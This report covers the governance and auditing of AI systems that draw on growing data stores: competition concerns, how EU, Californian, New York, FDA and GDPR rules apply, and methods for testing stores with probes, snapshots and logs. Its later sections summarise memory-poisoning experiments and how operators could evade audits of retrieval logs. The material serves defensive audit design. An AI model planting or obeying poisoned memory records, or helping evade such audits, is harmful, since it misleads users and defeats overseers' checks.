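The most valuable data for companies that use AI may be their own. In the customer service experiment described earlier, Mistral Large got much better when it could read another model's notes. Competitors can't get the same benefit without a copy, so such notes protect their owner's lead as long as their contents stay secret.

In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, an August 2026 article on the website Lawfare, William Dinneen and Ben Vagle argue that the leading AI developers could take this advantage away. These companies currently say they don't train their models on data from business customers. Dinneen and Vagle expect that as the developers gain market power, they will have more incentive to change or get around that promise. Business data would improve the developers' models and widen their lead over models that anyone can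 download. Customers would then depend even more on the developers, who could eventually learn enough about an industry to compete with their own customers.

Retrieval makes this concern more plausible. A company that uses an outside model with its own data store sends the most relevant passages to the provider with every request. The provider never receives the whole store at once, but over time it may receive most of the parts that matter. If the provider trained a model on those passages, the knowledge would move into the model's weights, and competitors using that model could benefit from it.

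Some customers share the concern. Will Wilson, chief executive of the software company Antithesis, told Semafor in July 2026 that companies have to use the developers' products to keep up, but that this means sending their intellectual property to a business that might try to replace them. He said he was not scared of Anthropic in particular.

Dinneen and Vagle's argument depends largely on whether customers can leave. Semafor reports that open models are quickly catching up at a fraction of the cost, and a company can run them on its own computers without sending any data to a developer. If open models stay close behind, a developer that broke its promise could lose the customers whose data it wanted. The argument is stronger if the gap widens, because customers would have to choose between protecting their data and using the best models. It is a prediction about incentives, so it doesn't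 require any developer to have broken its promise so far.

### Secrecy and sharing

Exclusive data can also make an AI system harder for outsiders to assess. Klein and colleagues point out that search engines usually keep their usage data private, which stops academics and public authorities from checking claims about it. Access to data also determined what the studies in this section could measure. Chiou and Tucker had only traffic figures from outside the search engines, so they could look only for a change in total traffic. Klein and colleagues could separate rare queries from common ones because Cliqz ran the experiment for them, and Allcott and colleagues needed Bing's internal records. None of these studies used Google's own search logs, although the policy debate is mostly about Google.

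The same problem applies to safety. If only one firm has a data store, outsiders can't reproduce what its system does with that store, even if they have the same model. A firm whose data strongly protects its lead could therefore gain a lot of power in its market and also be the only one able to measure what its system can do.

Sharing the data also puts users' privacy at risk. AOL once released the search records of 658,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified user 4417749, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Removing rare queries would give people more privacy, since few others type the same words. But the Cliqz experiment suggests that rare queries are also the most useful ones to a small competitor, so a regulator that removes them may also remove much of the data's value.

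Some data is also dangerous to share. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, could still use hazardous biology text once someone put it in their input. Each additional firm that receives such text therefore adds a place from which it could leak or reach a model. The risk is small for an index of public web pages, which people can already search, and much larger for unpublished research. Opening a store to safety testers carries less of this risk than sharing it with competitors, because testers can run the system where the data already is, without taking a copy.

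## What current rules treat as the thing to be assessed

Whether anyone tests an AI system together with its data store depends partly on what the law requires them to test. The main rules for advanced models in the EU, California and New York impose no new duty just because a system's data store grows tenfold while its model stays the same. Rules on medical devices and personal data can impose one, as can the EU's rules on high-risk systems once they apply.

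### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places separate duties on providers of models and providers of AI systems. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many products.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that a company becomes the provider of a system when it builds another developer's model into its own product. The duty to evaluate the model stays with the developer. Unless the Act bans the system's use or classes it as high-risk, the company's own duties are mostly about transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. A law firm that puts ten times as many contracts into its search tool therefore has no new duties under the Act.

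The model's developer gains no new duties either, because its duties depend mainly on training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. So far it has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

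Under the guidelines, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially computation that updates its weights. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't count computation spent on evaluations. Adding a customer's documents after release involves no training, so it doesn't change the total.

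Counting the computation used to build an index would make little difference. Turning the text in Fang and colleagues' store into vectors took about 0.014% of the 10²⁵ operations at which the threshold is set.

The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk when its training compute is below the threshold. The criteria in an annex to the Act include the tools the model can use and how many businesses use it, so the Commission could take retrieval into account. But it would have to decide to open a case, because growth in the model's data store doesn't start the procedure.

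### A hypothetical model below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 5.8 trillion tokens. The guidelines give a formula for estimating the training computation C of many language models from the number of weights P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For this model, C is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 30% below the threshold. The developer then adds a large data store. If the store has a compute multiplier of 2.88, the figure Fang and colleagues published for their largest model, the system would match a model trained with

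2.88 × 7 × 10²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

on one benchmark. That is twice the threshold, but the official count is still 7 × 10²⁴. For this model, any multiplier above 1.43 would be enough to pass 10²⁵.

The calculation illustrates the gap but is poor evidence of its size. It assumes that the multiplier holds for a model trained with almost ten times as much computation as Fang and colleagues' largest model, although their multipliers mostly fell as the models grew. It also uses only MMLU, and a store could improve performance much more, or not at all, on the dangerous tasks that worry regulators.

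The multiplier also makes a modest improvement sound large. On the curve Fang and colleagues used to calculate it, a model trained with 7 × 10²⁴ operations scores 85.5% on MMLU, and one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ scores 87.9%. Nearly tripling the computation adds only 2.4 points because the scores are already close to the ceiling.

The comparison is also uneven, because only the smaller model has a data store. The Act uses the threshold to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones. The developers of those models can add data stores too, and if both models had the same store, the smaller one would probably still be less capable. The example is more worrying if the smaller model's store holds dangerous data that nobody else has.

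Training computation also misses other sources of capability. Better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and under the guidelines the developer need not count the computation that went into the larger model.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For the hypothetical model above, that threshold is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

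A company that attaches a data store to a model does no training, so it can't reach this limit however large the store is. Hacker and Holweg therefore argue that the limit should be combined with "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious new risks. A system that searches an ordinary company archive would normally pass this check, but one that searches a nuclear regulator's files probably would not. Its builder would then take on a model provider's duties even though the model's weights had not changed.

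They would keep this exception for potentially catastrophic data. For less extreme failures, they think liability law works better, and they give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated manual and gets a worker injured. A model evaluation would often find that the assistant's answers matched the manual. The fault is in the choice of documents, and the organisation that chose them would be liable. This is a good argument against treating every company with a document store as a model provider. Liability gives the company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't require anyone to test the system before an accident.

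### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluators

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they are meeting their duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to these models "and not AI systems". But developers who sign the code agree to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the architecture of the systems that will contain it, which brings the chapter closer to system evaluation.

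Developers must evaluate a model with tools and supporting software like those it will have in use, and the evaluations must match the skill of the people who might misuse it. A developer that expects customers to connect its model to document search should therefore test it that way. However, the chapter doesn't specify what the documents should contain, even though the contents mattered a great deal in the safety experiments. A test with harmless documents could meet the requirement as written and still miss what the model would do with dangerous ones.

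Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, for example if the model gains new tools or companies start building it into systems in a very different way. A tenfold larger store of accumulated data would require an update if it gave the model dangerous new abilities, but its size alone would not. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed.

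These duties work best when the developer also runs the finished product. A developer that offers a chatbot must monitor its model as part of that chatbot, including any search index the chatbot uses. When other companies use the model in their products, the developer has to document only what it knows about that use, and it may never learn that a customer's private data store has grown.

The chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They also warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon no longer match the Act's definition of systemic risk.

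### High-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems suit growing data stores better because they apply to the whole system. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

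Once the rules apply, a provider must show that its system meets the requirements before putting it on the market. This process is called a conformity assessment. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which is a change that meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

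If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider of the modified system.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, lists new data sources among the changes that may alter a system's risks. In one of his examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants. Its human resources department then starts using the system to decide on promotions, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. He finds it harder to classify routine retraining on another year of job applications. A data store that only gains more records of the same kind is closer to the retraining case.

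Whether growth in a system's data store counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on the first assessment. For example, a store might grow from 10,000 records to 100,000. If the provider planned for that growth and assessed the system on that basis, the growth is not a substantial modification. If the provider assessed the system with 10,000 records and made no plans for growth, the increase could be one, but only if it affected compliance, for instance by making the system less accurate. Schnurr notes that providers can reduce the number of later assessments by defining the first one broadly.

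The Act makes a specific exception for systems that continue to learn after release, as long as the provider set out the changes in advance. An agent that writes its own memory seems to fit this description. A document archive fits less clearly, since the system may use new documents in the same way as old ones. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr's paper appeared in June 2026.

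Checking each system separately can miss how a change in one affects the others. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarms on the ward. An update improves the first system but changes the meaning of its scores, so the alarms may become less reliable. The hospital's combined system has changed even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification. A shared data store could cause the same problem if one system writes records that others read.

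Other duties will continue whether or not a system changes. Providers must monitor performance after release. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act defines input data as data from which the system produces its output, which arguably includes retrieved records. If so, this duty would apply to a store of poor-quality records, whatever its size.

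According to Mayer Brown, the rules will apply to systems already in service on the start date only if their design later changes significantly. If a private company installed a recruitment tool in early 2027 and let its data store grow for years, the tool might stay exempt because its design had not changed.

For face search, the reference database helps determine whether the rules apply. Draft Commission guidance from May 2026 describes biometric identification as matching a person against such a database, so a company can't avoid that category by pointing out that its algorithm identifies nobody without the database. Once a system is in the category, a larger database doesn't move it into a stricter one.

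### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models". These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer, but adding documents to a data store does not increase it. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year.

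A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could choose to count a much larger data store as a substantial modification, but the law doesn't require it to.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has two exclusions that matter for data stores. The first covers information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which puts the marginal-risk argument into law. It could exclude dangerous text that a system finds on a public website, but not the same kind of text from unpublished research. The second covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a system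 only copied out a dangerous passage, its developer might argue that the search software was responsible.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state might therefore learn of a harmful combination of model and data, but only after something has gone wrong.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act has no separate trigger for data stores either.

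The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and creates no legal duty. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Depending on those standards, an audit of the controls could examine how a company manages its data stores.

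### Rules that reach data or later change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical software in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell a device that uses AI can include a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

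Suppose a device helps doctors diagnose skin cancer by comparing a patient's photo with past cases. Its plan might let the collection grow from 10,000 cases to 100,000 without a new application, provided the device still finds at least 95% of cancers in a fixed test after each addition. If the rate fell to 93%, the manufacturer couldn't release that update under the plan. The FDA's guidance covers only medical devices, and it is mainly about retraining models, so a manufacturer would have to adapt it to a data store.

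Data protection law applies to a data store directly if the store contains personal data. Germany's data protection authorities issued joint guidance on RAG in October 2025 that covers the documents and the vector index as well as the language model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the operator needs a legal basis for using the records and must respect the purpose for which it collected them. When someone has a right to have their data erased, the operator must delete any copy in the index as well as the original document. The German authorities say RAG can make answers more accurate and easier to trace to a source, but they warn that adding a lawful data store doesn't fix the legal problems of a model trained unlawfully.

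The GDPR can also require a new review when a store grows. Organisations must assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data, and must review that assessment at least when the risk changes. If a hospital expanded its assistant's search from one department's records to those of ten, it would probably have to review its assessment, even if the model stayed the same. European regulators acted against Clearview's photo collection under the same body of law. But the GDPR protects people whose data is in the store, so a tenfold increase in chemistry papers would not require a review, however dangerous their contents.

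### The case for triggers based on the model

Training computation is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. The Commission's guidelines require this estimate, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The estimate can be as simple as the multiplication above, and it may be off by up to 30%. Nobody can estimate the effect of customers' data stores that early, because many of them don't exist yet.

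A very large training run is also hard to hide, since it occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks. A limit on the size of data stores would be much easier to avoid, because an operator could divide a store in two, replace documents with summaries, or search the web instead. Such a limit would also cover huge archives of harmless invoices but not a small collection of dangerous papers.

It also takes less work to regulate one developer than all of its customers. Hacker and Holweg argue that the developer usually has the most technical ability to add safeguards and can do so once for everyone who builds on the model.

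A rule can also use the model to decide who has duties but apply those duties to more than the model, as the Code of Practice partly does. The number of computing operations used in training largely determines which developers it covers, but their evaluations must account for the tools and software expected to be used with the model. Regulators could keep the training threshold and still ask for more realistic tests that include data stores.

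Someone could connect a small, freely downloadable model, below the training-computation threshold, to a private store of hazardous data without triggering the systemic-risk rules in the EU or the frontier-model rules in California and New York. If the system also has no high-risk use and the store has no personal data, none of the rules described here would require anyone to test it. The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" and says it may change its approach. In California, a state agency must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

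The table shows where each rule stands in December 2026 if the model stays the same and its data store grows tenfold.

| Rule | What it assesses | Does the growth create a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model, mainly by training computation | No, unless the Commission designates the model |
| EU guidelines on modifiers | Changes to the model, by computation used | No |
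| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Models with systemic risk, tested with expected tools | Only if it materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The whole system | Only if unplanned, and it affects compliance or changes the purpose |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | No, unless the developer counts it as a substantial modification |
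| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | No separate duty |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Companies' internal controls | No legal duty; standards due in January 2027 |
| FDA change control plans | The medical device | Testing if the plan covers it; possibly a new application if not |
| GDPR and German guidance on RAG | Use of personal data, including in the store | Yes, a review if the risk to people changes |

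## Methods for auditing and governing data stores

An operator or outside auditor can measure what a data store adds to an AI system, whether or not a law requires it. The basic method is an experiment that keeps the model fixed, changes only the store, and counts how often the system succeeds at tasks that matter for safety. *Remembering More, Risking More* used this design on agent memory, and it should work for other stores too. An audit has six steps:

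1. Define the system. Record the versions of the model and the embedding model, the search settings, the tools, the instructions, and who can write to the store.
2. Freeze a snapshot of the store.
3. Run a fixed set of probes with the store switched on and switched off.
4. Run the same probes on older and newer snapshots.
5. Inspect the records that the system retrieved, and find out where they came from.
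6. Decide how much growth, or what kind of change, will require another test.

### Freezing the system and its store

Almost any setting can change an audit's result, so the auditor needs an exact record of the system under test. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, an evaluation library that gives each run a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the run's model, data, metrics and settings. If two runs have different fingerprints, they were different tests. Results can still vary between runs with the same fingerprint, since a model can answer the same request differently each time.

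A store that people edit every day also needs a record of its past states. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps every version of each document. Whenever someone publishes a change, the software saves a checkpoint that lists the current version of every document. An auditor can use a checkpoint to rebuild the store as it stood six months earlier.

Each version also has a hash, a code calculated from its text, author, date and the previous hash, so if someone changes an old version, the later hashes no longer match. Someone with full access to the store could still recalculate every hash, so an auditor should keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere. Sulpovar and colleagues planned a tampering test but had not yet run it. Sulpovar works at PromptOwl, which develops the software.

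Copying the documents alone is not enough to reproduce a search, because an approximate index can return different documents for the same question. Sulpovar and colleagues built a synthetic store of 1,060 documents and ran each of 50 questions 20 times, keeping the top three documents each time. Keyword search always returned the same three for a given question, but vector search returned varying sets for 40 of the 50 questions. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets as the number of shared documents divided by the number of distinct documents across both, so two sets of three that share two documents score 2/4 = 0.5. The average score for vector search was 0.61.

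The test was severe because the researchers rebuilt the index after every five runs, added the documents in a new order each time, and chose a setting that makes searches faster but less thorough. Still, operators rebuild indexes too, and an auditor who rebuilds one from the same documents may test a slightly different system. A snapshot should therefore include the index as well as the documents.

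Nobody outside the search company can freeze a live web index. The nearest substitute is to save every page the system retrieves during the test, along with the search that found it. ContextNest can save copies of outside material in this way, and keeps them for 30 days by default. An auditor can then replay the saved pages to another model, but if that model runs a different search, there is no saved result to return. The auditor should also run the probes with web search on and off on the same day, repeat them later, and report the dates.

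### Choosing and running the probes

The probes should cover the harms that worry the operator, such as leaks of private details or help with a dangerous procedure. For dangerous subjects, an auditor can use safer stand-ins, as O'Brien and colleagues did with questions about related biology. Some probes should need only one record and others should need several combined, because lookup questions alone would not test for derivation. It also helps to include a few control questions that the store can't help with, because if scores on those change between snapshots, something other than the store has probably changed.

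The store must be read-only during the test so that an agent can't save its answer to a probe and retrieve it in the next round. The auditor should also keep the probes secret from the people who maintain the store, who could otherwise remove the relevant documents before the test and put them back afterwards.

When the system declines a request, the auditor should record whether it refused on safety grounds or only lacked the information. Answers vary between runs, so the auditor should run each probe several times and decide in advance what counts as a success, such as at least two successful runs out of three.

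### A worked example

Suppose an operator runs 200 probes on an AI laboratory assistant and counts those in which it completes a hazardous task. The count is 20 without the data store, 30 with a January snapshot of the store and 60 with a June snapshot. Before the test, the operator decided to accept a rise of at most 10 percentage points above the no-store baseline.

The success rates are 10%, 15% and 30%. Taken separately, their 95% intervals are roughly 7 to 15%, 11 to 21% and 24 to 37%. But the same 200 probes produced all three rates, so the auditor can make a more precise comparison by counting the probes whose result changed. If n is the number of probes, g the number that went from failure to success, and l the number that went from success to failure, then

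change = (g − l) / n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose that, of 200 probes, 36 went from failure to success between January and June and 6 went from success to failure. The change is 30/200, or 15 percentage points, and the standard error is √(42 − 4.5)/200, or about 3.1 percentage points.

| Comparison | Failure to success | Success to failure | Change in points | 95% interval |
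|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store to January | 20 | 10 | +5 | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| January to June | 36 | 6 | +15 | 9.0 to 21.0 |
| No store to June | 46 | 6 | +20 | 13.5 to 26.5 |

The June store fails the test because even the low end of its interval is above the 10-point limit. The operator should stop using the records added since January and investigate.

The January result is less clear. The rise is not statistically significant, but the operator still can't accept the store because the interval extends slightly past the limit. With 800 probes and the same proportions, the interval would be 2.3 to 7.7 points, and the operator could accept it.

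To investigate the June result, the operator can look up which documents the system retrieved for the 36 probes that newly succeeded. Suppose most of the relevant text comes from 40 new documents. The operator removes them from a copy of the June snapshot and reruns the probes. If successes fall back to about 30, the operator can restore the other new records and keep those 40 out. If successes stay near 60, other records probably supply the same information.

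The intervals assume that the probes are independent and represent a wider set of hazardous tasks. If one document explains 25 of the new successes, they are weaker evidence than 25 independent successes would be. A 30% success rate also does not mean a 30% chance of harm, which depends as well on who uses the system and what they could do without it.

### Logs and checks on the store's contents

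Tracing a capability gain to particular documents requires a log of what the system retrieved. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use, and examines what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already offer. All four provide tools for recording or citing retrieved sources. But these records have no cryptographic protection against tampering, and the model writes the citations, so a citation doesn't prove that the answer came from that source.

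Retrieval logs work best when the operator cooperates. Ansari considered twelve kinds of adversary, defined by their resources and role, and judged the logs partly effective against four and fully adequate against none. An operator with something to hide could omit entries or connect a different data store during the audit. Logging each request also affects users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. The ratings of each method's readiness are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed on five.

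With a log and a snapshot, software can check some things without asking another model to judge them. AuditKIT has seven checks of this kind:

- The system retrieved all the evidence it needed.
- That evidence was still in the model's final input.
- The documents were up to date.
- The user had the right to see them.
- The cited passages exist and support the answer.
- The numbers are correct.
- The system declined to answer only when the store didn't contain the answer.

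If the log lacks the information for a check, AuditKIT returns "unknown" instead of counting a failure. Arora and colleagues present seven case studies, but none includes results from these checks. The checks also assess the quality of answers more than their danger. For example, instructions for making a toxin could pass every check if they were up to date, correctly cited and accessible to the user.

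Old versions of documents often sit beside new ones, which makes it harder to check that documents are current. Sulpovar and colleagues asked 30 questions on which current and archived documents gave conflicting answers. Selecting approved documents by their labels produced 29 correct answers. Keyword search produced 28 with the archived versions included and 27 without them. These differences are too small to show which method is best. In one failure, the system was asked what format a company used for error messages. It retrieved an archived standard and confidently described a format that the company had dropped.

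### Auditing a private store

Inspection is harder when a store holds trade secrets or personal data, because an outside auditor may have no right to read it. One solution is to run the tests where the data is kept. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, describes how All of Us, a health research programme, gives researchers access to its records. Researchers must pass an exam, and their institution must sign a contract taking responsibility for their actions. They then analyse the data inside a controlled computing environment and can't take individual records out. Whole genomes and other sensitive data require a higher level of access.

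An auditor could work the same way, by running secret probes on the operator's computers and taking away only the scores and the snapshot's hash. If a result looked worrying, someone with permission to see the records could examine them. All of Us also stops researchers from taking out models they have trained on its data, which limits its usefulness for training. That restriction wouldn't hinder an audit, since the auditor doesn't need to take a model away.

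Outsiders would still have to trust that the tested store was the one in everyday use. Special hardware can already prove which program ran on a computer, and such proofs might eventually help. According to Ansari, none of the four providers he studied offers them through the interface that developers use to run its models.

### When to test again

Running every probe after every change would take too long for a store that changes hourly. With agent memory, filling the store can be the slowest part. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested several memory systems in *HEAMS* on questions about long conversation histories. One system took an average of 1,533 seconds per question, mostly to process and store the conversations. At that rate, 500 questions run one after another would take almost nine days. Each question had its own history, so the system had to fill a new store each time. An auditor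 can instead save one filled store as a snapshot and use it for every probe.

Proportional growth in a data store is a better trigger for retesting than a fixed number of new records. If capability rises roughly with the logarithm of store size, as Singh and colleagues' formula suggests for large stores, each doubling increases capability by about the same amount. As a store grew from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, testing at every doubling would take about ten tests, while testing after every additional million tokens would take 999.

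Some changes should trigger a test whatever the store's size, because even a small addition can matter a great deal. These include adding a new kind of source (such as unpublished laboratory reports), changing the model or search method, and letting more people or agents write to the store.

Between full tests, the operator can save money by repeating only the search for all 200 probes, which costs much less than generating answers, and then running the model only on probes whose retrieved text has changed. If a probe retrieves exactly the same text as before, the model's input hasn't changed and the old result still applies. This is better than running a small sample of the probes, which would catch only large changes. With 20 probes, a rise from 15% to 30% means six successes instead of three, which could easily be chance. Repeating the search works for simple RAG, but an agent that searches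 several times needs fuller testing because a change in one result can alter every later step.

### Screening what enters and leaves memory

An operator can also reduce the risk by controlling what a system stores and retrieves. Goel and colleagues, mostly at the Quebec AI institute Mila, tested this in a set of ten benchmarks of agent memory, covering performance, cost, privacy, users' control over their data and resistance to attack.

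Researchers added two screens to MilaMem, their own memory system. In each screen, a language model applied a written policy. A retention policy determined which incoming records to store, and a recall policy determined which retrieved records could reach the agent. For example, under the policy "Do not retain the user's health information", the system would discard a note about a medication schedule before storing it. In a privacy test, the recall policy let sensitive records reach the agent only if the task clearly needed them.

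| Result for MilaMem | Without screening | With screening | Policy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent leaked private information | 57.61% | 31.82% | Recall |
| Tasks with a helpful answer | 74.90% | 70.10% | Recall |
| Forbidden facts the system could still recall | Up to 100% | Up to 15.63% | Retention |
| Permitted facts it could recall | 100% | 84.47% | Retention |
| Poisoning attacks resisted | 40.00% | 88.61% | Both |

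The privacy results come from 729 tasks in which the agent wrote a message for a particular recipient. Its memory contained some details that belonged in the message and others that did not. The recall policy alone nearly halved the share of tasks with a leak, and the share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.86% to 45.95%. HippoRAG, another memory system in the comparison, would have ranked near the top on helpfulness alone, with helpful answers in 94.79% of tasks, but it leaked private information in 71.74%.

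For the poisoning test, the researchers planted 360 misleading or malicious records in memory and checked whether the agent's answers followed them. Screening incoming records raised resistance from 40% to 85%, and screening retrieved records raised it to 82.22%. Using both stopped only 13 more attacks than screening incoming records alone. With both in place, the most effective of the six attack types still worked almost a third of the time.

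The poisoning score counts only attacks, so a screen that blocked every record, useful or not, would score very well. The researchers put the malicious records directly into memory, so the tests don't show how easily a real attacker could get them there. They tested screening on one memory system, in chats with a single user, and ran each test once. Language models judged most of the answers, and the researchers had not compared those judgements with people's. The screening tests didn't vary how full the memory was, so it is unclear whether the protection would weaken as a store grows.

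### Deleting records

Deleting something from a store is in principle much easier than removing it from a model's weights, as in the pump manufacturer's case, but a fact can remain in a summary, a second document or a backup.

Goel and colleagues made 100 requests to forget a fact, phrased in ordinary language. The most successful system, MilaMem, carried out 47, Letta carried out 19, and three others carried out none. No system succeeded on more than 3.66% of requests to correct a fact. Some of the failures came from the test setup. For example, Mem0 can delete a record by its identification number, but the test didn't give the agent access to that function. Deleting a known record is fairly simple, but finding every record that contains or implies a particular fact is harder.

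The same test is a good model for auditing deletion. The researchers asked each question before and after the deletion request, and counted a success only if the agent had answered correctly beforehand. An auditor should also ask the questions with the data store switched off, in case the fact is in the model's weights too.

Deletion can conflict with keeping a full history for auditors. MilaMem hides deleted memories from search but keeps them in a raw log. ContextNest saves a complete copy of every tenth version of a document by default, and stores the versions in between as lists of changes. If an operator erases one of these lists to remove personal data, ContextNest can't rebuild the later versions that come before the next complete copy.

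ContextNest deletes the text of temporary copies of outside sources but keeps the hashes, so an auditor can see that something was there. The same approach could work for permanent documents, but after a deletion the auditor could no longer repeat a test on exactly the same store.

### Applying controls on training data to data stores

Other proposals aim to keep dangerous data away from AI systems. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make five main proposals in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, mostly with training data in mind. The table shows how well each would work for a store that a system consults at run time.

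| Proposal | For training data | For a run-time store |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Data producers put hidden markers in dangerous documents, and developers exclude documents that contain them | Works when someone adds a whole document, but can miss summaries and fragments |
| Filtering | Developers remove harmful text before training | Works, and the operator can filter again later |
| Reporting | Developers and data sellers disclose their datasets to an auditor | Difficult, because stores change often and have many operators |
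| Security | Developers and sellers protect datasets from theft | Applies directly |
| Identity checks | Data sellers verify who is buying certain datasets | Works for purchased data, but not for a company's own records |

Filtering is in some ways more useful for a data store than for training data. An operator can run a better filter on an existing store the day it becomes available, even if it comes too late for a model that has already been trained. But the filter in Nawal and colleagues' test missed most harmful pages unless it was also given the harmful request, so operators should filter again at retrieval, when the request is available.

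Reporting would need the most adaptation. Hausenloy and colleagues would require it only from developers whose training exceeds some threshold, which would exempt nearly every company that attaches documents to someone else's model. It might be more practical to require those companies to report the kinds of data in the store, a hash of a snapshot and the results of the probes. This would also reveal fewer trade secrets than handing over the documents.

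Hausenloy and colleagues list audits of retrieval data among existing methods. But they mainly discuss users who fill a model's input with harmful examples to get around its safeguards, and say little about a company's growing data store. They also acknowledge that data is easy to copy and hide, which is a problem for any control on it.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with technical restrictions to match the risk at each level. A dataset's level depends on how much training a model on it is likely to add to dangerous abilities.

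The restrictions would leave most biological data open. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, the main concern is data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Nobody can withdraw such data once it is on the open web, so the restrictions would work best for data that is not yet public.

A ranking of data based on its effect in training may not suit a data store that a model consults at run time. A table of thousands of mutations and their effects could teach a biological model a general pattern, while a language model that looks up ten rows gets only ten measurements. A single page of laboratory instructions would barely affect a training run but could be exactly what a retrieval system needs. The difference between training and run-time use is smaller for an agent that can run code, because it could train a specialised model on the whole table.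 Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that scientists are already combining biological models with general-purpose models and agents. Each type of data may therefore need one rating for training and another for use at run time.

Access restrictions are easier to apply to both model training and data stores. A database that verifies everyone who downloads a dangerous dataset limits who can train a model on the data and who can put it in a store. Approved researchers would still need safeguards on their own systems, because an assistant connected to the data could reveal it to colleagues who lack approval.

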